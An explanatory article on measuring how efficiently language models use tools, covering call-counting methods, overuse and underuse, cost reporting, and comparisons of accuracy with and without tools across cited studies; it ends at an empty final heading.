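# Measuring how efficiently language models use tools: call frequency and accuracy with and without tools

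## What a tool call is and why accuracy alone does not show efficient use

A large language model produces text. On its own, it cannot run a program or check today's share price, and it multiplies long numbers less reliably than a pocket calculator. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as calculators, code interpreters and search engines, and the model usually decides for each question whether to call one. A model that sends 2 + 3 to a calculator gets the same mark on a test as a model that answers 5 directly, but it takes longer and costs more. A test that records only right and wrong answers does not show this difference.

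To measure how efficiently a model uses tools, researchers run the same questions with and without tools, count the calls, and compare the results. In the survey *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define efficiency as achieving comparable results with fewer resources, or better results with similar resources. A model that never calls a tool and gets the hard questions wrong uses fewer resources, but it is not efficient by this definition.

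### One question, one call

Suppose a user asks how many bottles are in a warehouse with 347 crates of 28 bottles each, and the model can use one tool, a calculator.

1. The harness, which is the software between the model and its tools, sends the model the question and a definition of the calculator. The definition has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the input (here, one arithmetic expression).
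2. The model reads all this as text. Instead of an answer it writes a structured request, with the tool's name and the argument 347 × 28, and stops.
3. The harness runs the calculator and gets 9,716.
4. The harness sends the model a second request, containing the original question, the model's own call and the result. All of this now sits in the model's context, the text it has in front of it as it writes.
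5. The model answers 9,716, or writes another call.

The five steps follow OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, and other developers' models work in much the same way. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's Claude documentation. The tool call is the structured request in step 2, and a sentence announcing a call does not count as one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had to reason before acting. It wrote about calling tools but never produced a valid request, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

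Many current models can multiply 347 by 28 without a tool. For such a model, steps 2 to 4 did not improve the answer. It is 9,716 with or without the tool call, and the scorer marks it correct in both cases.

### Three ways to run a question

A model has no tools in a no-tool run, can choose whether to call them in an optional-tool run, and must call one in a forced-tool run. Developers can choose between these with a single setting, whose values OpenAI calls "none", "auto" and "required". Anthropic's *Define tools* lists "none", "auto" and "any", plus an option that forces one particular tool.

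Comparing no-tool runs with optional-tool runs shows how offering the tool changes a model's results, including the effect of the model's choices about when to use it. Comparing no-tool runs with forced-tool runs shows the effect of a call on a given question when the model has to make one. Comparing optional-tool runs with forced-tool runs shows how well the model chooses. If the two score the same and the optional runs contain half as many calls, the model skipped calls it didn't need. If the forced runs score higher, it also skipped some it needed.

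A tool can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, answered 99.4% correctly without the tool and 23.4% with it, yet it called the tool in only 7.8% of the runs where one was available. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it was offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A difference in accuracy between no-tool and optional-tool runs is therefore not necessarily caused by the tool calls.

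It also means that a no-tool run should leave the tool definitions out altogether. Setting the choice to "none" while still attaching them is not quite the same thing. On Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* puts the extra system prompt at 286 tokens whenever a request contains a tool, even under "none". (A token is a word or a piece of one, and the unit in which developers bill.)

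Six recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an error if an experimenter uses the setting that forces a tool call. Claude models that accept the setting skip the thinking they might otherwise do before the call, so a forced run can differ from an optional one both in whether the model calls a tool and in whether it thinks first. An experimenter can instead leave the setting on "auto" and instruct the model to call a tool first, but then has to check the log to see whether it did.

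### Overuse and underuse

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) divides tool overuse into redundant and irrelevant calls. A call is redundant when the model could have answered correctly without it, as with the bottle sum above. An irrelevant call uses a tool that cannot help with the question, such as a currency converter for the bottle sum.

Irrelevant and redundant calls need different tests. Whether a call is irrelevant depends only on the question and the tool, so an experimenter can settle it in advance by offering only irrelevant tools and counting any call as a mistake. Zeng and colleagues report that, in such a test, leading models made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and open-source models in 62.5%. Whether a call is redundant also depends on the model, because some models may be able to do a sum without a tool while others cannot. To find out, the experimenter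 has to run the model without tools. Calculating a rate of redundant calls also requires a rule for when a model "could have answered" without the tool.

Tool underuse is the opposite failure, in which a model makes no call on a question that it cannot reliably answer alone. It gets less attention than overuse, and attempts to reduce overuse can cause it. In its cookbook for developers, Anthropic warns that Claude "can be over-eager to call tools" and suggests a prompt that limits web searches to questions the model cannot confidently answer. But in the experiments in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompts that discouraged calls also reduced them on the hard tasks where the models needed them. Zeng and colleagues found that even without such prompts, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions that they got right in fewer than a fifth of 1,024 attempts without tools.

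An invented example shows why neither accuracy nor the number of calls is enough to measure efficient tool use. Four models answer 100 questions with access to a tool that is never wrong, and each model calls it at most once per question.

| Model | Questions it can answer alone | Calls on those | Calls on the others | Total calls | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
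| B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

A and B both answer every question correctly, but 60 of B's calls change nothing. A and C make 40 calls each, but C uses 30 of them on questions it could already answer and makes no call on 30 hard ones. C's lower score of 70 is a sign of this, but a poor tool could produce the same score. A and D have the same score and the same number of calls, so only a run without tools shows that D can answer 80 of the questions alone and that half of its calls were redundant.

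### What an unneeded call costs

The most obvious cost of a tool call is money. A calculator costs almost nothing to run, but Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches plus token costs, which can exceed the search fee. The guide's sample response uses one search and 6,039 input tokens to look up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, although the guide also lists established facts among the things Claude answers without searching.

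Each call also takes time because it adds at least one round trip between the model and the outside software. Anthropic acknowledges that on light tasks this overhead can take longer than the work itself.

Tool calls also take up space in the context. A search result stays in the conversation after the model has read it, and the model processes it again, as billed input, at every later step. Yang and colleagues describe this as a compounding cost, in which the output of one step becomes part of the input of the next. A needless search early in a long task therefore costs more than the same search at the end. Even a tool that the model never calls takes up some space, because its definition is also in the context.

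An unnecessary tool call can make a model get a question wrong. *WTU-EVAL* (Ning, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked about the weight of a quarter-pounder burger. The passage it was given contained the answer, which was that the weight had gone up from 113.4 grams, an actual quarter pound, to 120.5 grams. ChatGPT called a calculator anyway, entered the wrong numbers and gave a wrong answer. A count of calls alone would not distinguish this call from an unnecessary one that did no harm.

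### Why one run per question is not enough

Models normally choose each word with some randomness, so a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, and may call the calculator in only one of them. A single run is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do without tools. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), a test of scientific reasoning, reports that the 95% confidence interval around the accuracy of Google's Gemma3 27B was 14.1% wide after one run and 2.97% wide after three.

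Two common summaries of repeated runs are easy to confuse. Suppose a model attempts one question eight times without tools and gets it right twice. Its avg@8 is the share of the eight runs that were correct, which is 2/8, or 0.25. Researchers usually average this figure over all the questions in a test. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight runs is correct. Here the estimate is 1, because at least one run was correct.

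For smaller values of k there is a standard formula, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With n runs, of which c were correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked from the record all turn out to be failures. In the example, pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or about 0.46.

The gap between the two measures can also be large for current models. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes 69% of single runs. Over eight runs per task, it passes at least once on 87% of tasks but all eight times on only 44%.

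Avg@k is more useful than pass@k for judging tool calls. Pass@k shows whether at least one of k attempts is right, which is useful if someone can check the attempts and keep a correct one. But a person who asks a question once gets only one attempt. The model in the example would answer wrongly three times out of four, so a calculator call on that question is not redundant, even though pass@8 counts the question as solved. An average can also mislead, especially when it comes from few runs.

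### From Toolformer to direct measurement

The idea that a model should decide for itself when to call a tool goes back at least to *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023). The team had a model write possible calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on that text. To complete a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, for example, Toolformer would send 400 / 1400 to a calculator, get 0.29 back and write 29%. The team also tested the same model with its calls switched off. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, it scored 14.8% without calls and 40.4% with them. It called the calculator on 97.9% of the maths questions, probably in part because a call could begin whenever its marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. On a test of facts, when the marker had to be the most likely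 token, the model called on 40.3% of questions and tended to choose those it would have got wrong without a tool. Under the looser ten-token rule it called on 98.1%, and this selectivity disappeared. Schick and colleagues acknowledged that their model did not take into account the computation a call requires.

Ning and colleagues then tested whether models should call tools at all. They ran models with and without tools on six datasets labelled as requiring tools and five labelled as not requiring them, and recorded the call rate, the share of runs with at least one call. ChatGPT's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 89% without tools to 6% with them. Much of the drop came from trouble with the prompt format, since adding a few worked examples raised accuracy with tools to about 76%. A weakness of the design is that it labelled whole datasets. GSM8K, a collection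 of school maths problems, was labelled as requiring tools, yet ChatGPT solved 67% of the sampled problems without tools and 58% with them. Zeng and colleagues instead labelled each question separately for each model. They ran every question eight times without tools, classed it as simple for a model if at least half of those runs were correct, and then counted the calls the model made when tools were available.

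## How to count tool calls

One log can give several counts of tool calls, and studies do not all use the same one. Suppose a model attempts five questions with a search tool, and the harness stops any run after ten turns. A turn is one response that contains at least one call, plus the results of its calls.

1. The model answers the first question without a call.
2. On the second, it sends three searches in one response, reads the results and answers.
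3. On the third, its search returns an error. It searches again, gets a result and answers.
4. It answers the fourth without a call.
5. On the fifth, it sends one search per turn until the harness stops it, and never answers.

The log contains 15 calls.

| Count | Calculation | In this log | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call rate | runs with at least one call ÷ runs | 3/5 = 60% | how many calls a run contains |
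| Calls per question | calls ÷ runs | 15/5 = 3 | which runs the calls fall in |
| Tool-call turns per question | turns ÷ runs | 13/5 = 2.6 | extra calls within a turn |
| Total calls | sum over the test set | 15 | the number of runs |
| Invoke rate | calls in first responses ÷ runs | 5/5 = 100% | calls after the first response |

The total number of tool calls is useful for predicting a bill, but it grows with the number of questions and repetitions. You can use it to compare two models fairly only if both attempted the same questions the same number of times.

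The invoke rate comes from *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025). Despite its similar name, it differs from a call rate. In the log above, it is 100% even though two of the five runs contain no call, because it counts the three parallel searches separately. It also leaves out nine of the fifth run's ten calls because they came later. In most of the paper's experiments, no calls were left out this way, because the model could request tools only once per question. In the multi-step setup, the model could keep calling tools, so the invoke rate misses the later calls.

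Even a limited count of tool calls can be informative when reported with accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on its own correct answers that used a tool. Its invoke rate on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 7.2% to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Training on the model's correct answers without tools left accuracy at 64.6%, so training itself probably did not cause the drop. But these results do not show how many of the new calls caused wrong answers, because the model may also have learned to reason less before calling.

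### Parallel, failed and capped calls

Turns and calls differ most when a model sends many calls at once. In the agent logs of *IdeaTrail* (2026), a dataset of agents developing research ideas, messages with any calls contained 3.27 on average and 13 at most, so counting turns would give less than a third of the number of calls. Turns are a better guide to waiting time because parallel calls share a round trip, but the number of calls determines the bill from a search provider that charges per search.

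Counting calls by their identifiers is also risky. In 723 of the *IdeaTrail* logs, the same identifier appears on more than one call, so a script that counted distinct identifiers in each log would miss 8,464 calls, about 7% of the total.

Failed calls and retries need an explicit counting rule. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of planning in tool-using agents, counts every attempted call, including errors and repeats, in both successful and failed runs. When grading a task, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of customer-service agents, counts a required action only if the call succeeded, but counts a forbidden action even if the tool rejected it.

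Attempted calls are a better basis for measuring efficiency than successful calls, because a failed call still takes time and usually leaves an error message in the context. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, with its thinking mode off, tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. Counting only successful edits would give about 127 and omit nearly all the waste. Reporting the number of failures separately helps, since a high failure rate may point to a faulty tool or a model that cannot use it.

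When a cap on turns stops a run, the run's count is only a minimum. The fifth run in the invented log might have ended at the eleventh search or gone on to the three-hundredth. The longest of the Gemma runs reached 786 turns. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a test of 108 long tasks across everyday and professional software, capped runs at 100 turns and would have recorded 100 for a run like that. Average counts from studies with different caps are therefore hard to compare, and a study should give both its cap and the share of runs that reached it. The median is safer than the mean, because the cap does not change it as long as fewer than half the runs reach the cap. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, uses medians for run length and cost for this reason and because both have long tails.

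Some harnesses also let a model start a second agent, or subagent, with a single call. Yuan and colleagues treat everything the subagent does as part of that call. Under this rule, twelve searches count as one call if the model delegates them to a subagent, but as twelve if it runs them itself.

### How 0.9 calls per question can mean two things

Calls per question combines how often a model uses a tool at all with how many calls it makes once it has started:

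calls per question = call rate × mean calls in runs that call.

This is true by definition. If N runs contain T calls, and M of the runs contain at least one, then T/N = (M/N) × (T/M). In the log above, 3 = 0.6 × 5. (If no run contains a call, the last factor has no value and calls per question is simply 0.)

Suppose two models each attempt 100 questions and make 90 tool calls, an average of 0.9 per question. The first makes one call on each of 90 questions. The second makes nine calls on each of 10 questions and none on the other 90.

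If the first model has a problem, it is in how the model decides whether to call the tool. A developer could rewrite the tool's description, tell the model in the prompt to answer easy questions directly, or train it to do so. These changes make sense only if the model can answer those 90 questions without the tool.

The second model already doesn't call the tool in most runs, so a prompt that discourages calls is aimed at the wrong behaviour. The logs of the 10 runs where it does are the place to look for the cause. Those runs may involve hard questions that need nine searches, or the tool may keep returning results the model cannot use, in which case the fix may be in the tool. A limit of two calls per run would cut the second model's calls from 90 to 20 without affecting the first model. But if the questions did need nine searches, the limit would also produce up to 10 wrong answers.

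The mean number of calls among runs that use tools can be misleading in the same way. Ten such runs with a mean of nine calls could be nine runs with one call each and one run with 81.

### One query, 254 times

Something like that happened at the software company Funnel, according to Armin Catovic's *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026), an October post about an A/B test there. Funnel has an internal agent that looks up company data. In the test, Funnel randomly assigned each new user task to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

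GLM's tasks took 14% longer than Opus's, even though its model calls were faster, averaging 7.8 seconds against 18.1. GLM made more tool calls, 19 per task against 11, but the call counts do not fully explain the result. If each tool call took one model call, GLM would have spent about 148 seconds per task on model calls and Opus about 199, so GLM should still have finished first. The extra time probably went to running the tools or to additional model calls, but the post does not break the times down.

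GLM repeated one database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it repeated the query to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. Every call succeeded, so a count of failed calls would have missed the repetition.

Two runs like these can raise an average considerably. If a model completes 98 tasks with 11 calls each and two more with 113 and 254, its mean is 14.5 calls per task, although its median is still 11. Catovic reports neither medians nor the number of tasks, so it is unclear whether GLM usually made more calls than Opus or whether a few loops account for much of the gap. The difference matters to developers because a check for repeated queries would stop the loops but would do little to reduce unnecessary calls in other runs.

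Catovic blames much of this on the harness. Some saved instructions referred to database tables that did not exist, some tools returned results whose meaning was unclear, and nothing stopped a model from repeating itself. Opus got around most of these problems. This is one company's report on its own system, and it gives no accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence about the two models in general. It does show that an average can look reasonable even when one run contains hundreds of useless calls.

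### Why calls are a poor substitute for cost

Calls take very different amounts of time. A calculator answers almost at once. When Yuan and colleagues ran agents on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a call that started a subagent took an average of 322 seconds with Gemma and 916 with Qwen3.6-27B, both in thinking mode. Even calls to the same tool vary, since one command-line call may search a file for a word and another may run a whole test suite.

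Models may spend most of the running time generating text rather than using tools. In the same experiments, text generation took between 71% and 98% of that time. Yang and colleagues write the cost of an agent as the cost of its tokens plus separate terms for tools, memory and retries. A count of tool calls gives little information about the token cost.

The number of tool calls can also be a poor guide to generation time and cost. Among the sixteen systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B made the most tool calls, 7.68 per task, but spent the least time generating text, 5.86 seconds. It made less than four times as many calls as the system that made the fewest, while the cost of the full test ranged from $2.14 to $191.00, a factor of 89, across the thirteen systems with a price.

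A model may also replace calls with reasoning, which uses tokens, so which of two models is more efficient can depend on the unit. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, completed almost the same share of tasks, 30.6% and 29.9%. GPT-5 looks more efficient by turns, since it needed 18.7 on average and Claude needed 27.3. But GPT-5 was among the models that wrote more output tokens, while the Claude models wrote fewer and relied more on what their tools returned, so Claude looks better by that measure. In dollars, Claude 4 Sonnet was one of the two most expensive models in the test.

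Extra reasoning does not always raise the total. The Gemma model that had made so many failed edits averaged 108.8 turns with thinking off and 18.0 on the same tasks with thinking on. Much of that reduction came from avoiding the loop of failed edits, so reasoning did not simply replace tool calls.

### What to report next to the count

Recent guides to agent evaluation largely agree on which figures to report with a call count. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reporting tokens, retries, cost per successful task, and the median and 95th percentile of completion time, including the tools' running time. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) adds the amount actually billed and a split between cached and uncached input tokens, because providers commonly charge less for context they have stored from earlier turns.

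*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that token counts cannot be compared across models, and recommends reporting dollars per attempt and per verified success, with the prices stated. Elapsed time can include infrastructure pauses, so *The Default Trap* compares calls and tokens instead.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* comes close to this standard. It reports success, tokens, model time, tool calls and dollar cost for each system, except for three systems whose dollar cost is missing because they had no price per token. Readers can use these figures to calculate the cost per passed task. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 of 555 tasks for $16.12, or about 3.5 cents per passed task. Claude Opus 5 came second on accuracy and cost $191.00, or more than 41 cents per passed task. However, the efficiency figures are averages, so a system with a few very long runs could look the same as one that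 is consistently a little slow. The times also exclude the time tools take to run.

Upper percentiles would show the difference, and runaway runs are common enough to justify reporting them. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in 90 combinations of model, harness and test. The mean was above the median in 89 of them, and in the three most skewed it was roughly seven to twelve times the median. In one combination, a Qwen model on software-repair tasks, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total, and almost all of the tokens went to failed attempts. *SkillGym* (2026), which analyses logs of successful agent runs, gives the median and 95th percentile for calls per message and tokens per call. Giving both figures for calls per run would reveal a loop like Funnel's if loops occurred in more than one run in twenty. The maximum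 is also worth reporting because it would reveal rarer loops.

Low figures need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the *Tool Decathlon* tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.3 turns, the fewest of the 17 model configurations, but completed only 3.7% of the tasks. Li and colleagues observed that the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes gave up early.

A difference of around 10% on a single task may be no more than variation between runs, according to *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). The study repeated each task ten times on the same code, and the highest-usage run typically used around 2.5 times as many input tokens as the lowest.

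## What changes when the same questions are asked with and without tools

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in no-tool runs and 80 in optional-tool runs. The ten extra correct answers may not all come from the model's tool calls, because offering a tool changes several other things at the same time.

Most obviously, a model with tools can get information it did not have. The tool's description can also change the model's answers without any call, as the weather tool did for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the anemometer example. If the model does call a tool, it has to interrupt its reasoning, write a valid request and resume when the result comes back, which creates new ways to make mistakes. The outcome also depends on how well the model chooses when to call. In many experiments, the instructions and the limits on working time change too.

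The gain is also a net figure. With tools, the model may have corrected ten answers and got no new ones wrong, or corrected 25 and got 15 new ones wrong. Some of those answers would have changed between runs anyway.

### When the tool cannot help

Paturi and colleagues, who reported the drop from 98.2% to 63.5% correct described earlier, removed the effect of the tool's information by choosing questions for which it should not matter. They wrote 500 pairs of queries, 50 in each of ten domains, with one tool per domain. One query in each pair needs the tool, and the other is on the same subject but outside the tool's function. With a tool that computes definite integrals, for example, the first query asks for the integral of x² from 0 to 2, and the second asks for the indefinite integral of x².

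Each of six models then faced four conditions, with one run per query in each:

1. the query that needs the tool, with the tool available;
2. the query that does not need it, with no tool;
3. the same query as in 2, with the tool available;
4. the same query again, with the tool available, after a conversation in which the model had already called the tool to answer the paired query.

The prompt did not tell the models whether to use the tool. The table gives the results, in percent, for the queries that did not need the tool. Its last column repeats condition 3 with an extra instruction.

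| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool offered | Call rate, tool offered | Correct, after an earlier call | Correct, tool offered with extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 39.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 56.0 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 63.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
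| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 83.6 |

Tool calls can have caused at most as many lost answers as there were runs with a call. Flash-Lite's correct answers fell from 497 without the tool to 117 with it, and it called the tool in 39 runs. Even if the answer changed from right to wrong in all 39, those runs would account for only 7.8 of the 76 percentage points lost. At least 341 of its 380 lost answers therefore came in runs without a call. Doing the same subtraction for each of the six models and adding the results gives at least 489 of 1,056 lost answers in runs without a call.

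Llama called tools in 380 runs and lost 289 answers, so calls could explain all of its losses or very few. Grok called tools in 80 runs and still answered all 500 questions correctly, so its calls caused no wrong answers.

The totals also combine changes in opposite directions. GPT-OSS 20B's score fell by only 1.2 points when the tool was added, but the model lost 14 correct answers and gained 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed by 2.4 points between the third and fourth conditions, while the model recovered 74 lost answers and lost 86 others. With an earlier call, the six models together recovered 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but lost 232 that had stayed correct until then. Each model saw each query only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. Such variation can hardly explain Flash-Lite's 380 losses, though, because that model got 99.4%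 right without the tool.

The losses seem to come more from the models misunderstanding what they were allowed to answer. They were worst on questions close to the tool's function. The median model got 37% of the indefinite integrals right, compared with 91% of the questions about measurement. Paturi and colleagues therefore added a four-sentence instruction saying that the tools were optional and did not limit what the model could answer, and that it should answer directly when the tool did not fit. This raised the average over the six models from 63.5% to 88.0%. The tools had not changed, so most of the original loss must have come from how the models interpreted the offer of a tool.

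On queries that needed the tool, the instruction made GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate but Llama more accurate. GPT-OSS called the tool on 72.4% of these queries instead of 94.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, but its call rate barely changed, so fewer calls cannot explain the drop. Llama's share rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, though it called the tool nearly every time with or without the instruction.

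The study ran each condition only once and reported no confidence intervals, so the small differences mean little. Some questions are also more relevant to the tool than the design intends. For example, a unit converter could work out how many metres are in a kilometre. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models under test, marked the answers. If it favoured its own family, the true Gemini losses would be larger than reported, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the main result. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of them hardly suffered, so only testing can show whether a current model has the problem.

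### Adding the ingredients one at a time

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of each part of a tool-using system. They started with a model reasoning step by step without tools, then added the parts in stages. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on 500 GSM8K maths problems, each in a clean version and in four versions padded with distracting sentences. The table gives the percentage correct over all five versions.

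| Condition | What it adds | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tool | (starting point) | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Prompt in tool-call style, no tool | the prompt format | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | the calling procedure | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | the tool's results | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The effects of the steps add up to the whole difference. For Qwen3-4B, the prompt format lowered the score by 0.6 points, the calling procedure lowered it by 54.2, and the working calculator raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling procedure the "tool-use tax".

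The 54.2 is probably too high an estimate of that tax. The tool prompt tells the model to call the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head", so these runs are closer to forced-tool runs than to optional ones. Part of the drop therefore comes from requiring the model to rely on a calculator that returns nothing useful, and the recovery with a working calculator is too high by the same amount. A fairer control would offer an uninformative tool without telling the model to depend on it.

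It is safer to skip the non-working calculator and compare the second row with the fourth. Accuracy falls by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B between the tool-style prompt without a tool and the working calculator. Qwen3-32B lost 12.8 of its 15.6 points when the prompt changed, before it had any tool to call. The order of the answer and the working may also matter, because it differs between the first and last prompts. In the step-by-step reasoning prompt, the model is told to calculate first and then answer, while in the working-calculator prompt it is told to answer first and then explain briefly.

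In a further test, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the problem, whatever the model had typed in. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose to 89.2%, but GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2%, lower than its accuracy without a tool. GPT-4.1-mini often failed to pass on a correct answer it had just received, so unhelpful calculator results cannot be the only cause of its errors.

Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K figures do not support a causal role for distracting text, although they present the tax as something that appears when the input contains such text. On the clean problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% without tools and 51.2% with them, a gap of 39.8 points, compared with 33.4 over all versions. The gap was also larger on clean text for the other two models. The most damaging distractors, sentences about another person doing something similar, lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 9.6 points without tools and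 by 3.2 with the calculator, so if anything they narrowed the gap.

The kind of task mattered much more. On HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several passages and could use tools to search and read them, none of the three models lost more than 2.5 points overall. One likely reason, the paper suggests, is that a single bad step ruins a chain of arithmetic, whereas a model can often recover a fact from partial evidence or memory.

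Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the models needed the calculator in cases where it appeared to help. Qwen3-4B got 673 cases right with a working calculator and wrong with a non-working one, but it had answered 603 of these (89.6%) correctly with no tool. For the other two models, the share was 94.0% and 95.4%. Of the errors Qwen3-4B made with the working calculator, 79.4% were on cases it had solved with no tool. These are single runs, so the exact shares would shift on repetition, but only a great deal of noise could reverse them.

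### A weak no-tool run makes a tool look good

The measured gain from a tool also depends on how strong the no-tool baseline is. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) showed this for an earlier generation of models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*. Their 342 experiments covered four models, four datasets and five ways of prompting a model to use a search engine or a calculator. The models learned the tool format from three to seven worked examples in the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues found no general improvement from tools, although earlier papers had mostly reported gains from such methods. A method without tools had the best average score in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

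A common way to test models without tools, used for Toolformer among others, was to keep the tool prompt but disable the calls, so that the model had to write the tool's output itself. This is convenient, but it makes the model work in a format designed for tool use. Jacovi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and found that each beat the other about equally often. A study that tries only one of them may therefore underestimate what the model can do alone and overstate the tool's benefit.

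*Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) also tested whether tools help on harder questions, those with very large numbers or very obscure names, and found no systematic gain there either. Most of the mistakes it examined came from bad tool calls, not bad results, and using tools cost up to ten times as much as using none. Jacovi thought training models to use tools was more promising than showing them a few examples, and developers have since done that. The scores are now out of date, but the warning about relying on a single no-tool baseline still holds.

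Some gains are too large for a weak baseline to explain. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) gave 29 chemistry tools, including neural networks that predict reactions, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the tools, GPT-4o's score rose from 12% to 78% on predicting the outcome of a reaction and from 0% to 42% on proposing a way to make a given compound.

On exam questions, the same agent mostly did worse than the model without tools. GPT-4o fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on school and college questions and from 40.5% to 33.8% on graduate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell on both, although it gained about five points on college-level calculations. A score pooled over all the chemistry questions would have hidden both the large gains and the losses.

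A chemist who reviewed GPT-4o's failures with the team found different causes in the two groups. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly from imperfect predictions that the model passed on. On the school and college questions, more than 90% of the 64 errors were mistakes in the model's reasoning. But the agent also worked in a fixed loop of thought, action and observation that the plain models did not have, so the loop could explain the exam losses as easily as the tools could. The jump from 0% to 42% is much more likely to come from the tools, since a loop alone seems unlikely to enable a model to plan a synthesis.

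### Right answers with weaker working

A tool can raise a model's accuracy while making its written solutions worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which running Python code helps but is not enough for a full solution. With a code interpreter, the average share of correct answers rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. But among problems with a correct final answer, the solutions written with the tool were on average slightly worse. In a typical failure, the model tried many cases in code and reported the pattern when the problem called for a proof. They call this tool-induced myopia.

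The average effect is modest. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the no-tool solution in 52.4% of comparisons and the tool solution in 47.6%. Solutions written with the tool left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without it. The share of missing steps rose for all seven models, by 0.7 to 5.0 points, though a solution that reaches the answer by a different valid route also scores worse on this measure.

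The paper's abstract reports an accuracy gain of up to 19.3 points with tools and no-tool reasoning that wins up to 41.5% more often, but these figures come from different models. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the 19.3 points, and the judge slightly preferred the solutions it wrote with the tool. The 41.5% matches GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 30.0% to 28.7% when it had the tool. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest gain, 12.5 points, and the judge clearly preferred its tool solutions as well. So by the judge's comparisons, the two models that gained most in accuracy did not reason worse with the tool.

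Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also report call rates, which many such comparisons omit. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. For most models, the quality gap between solutions with and without tools was wider on problems where the model made more calls. The calls may not have caused the wider gap, because harder problems probably lead to more calls and are also harder to write up well.

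### What the laboratories publish

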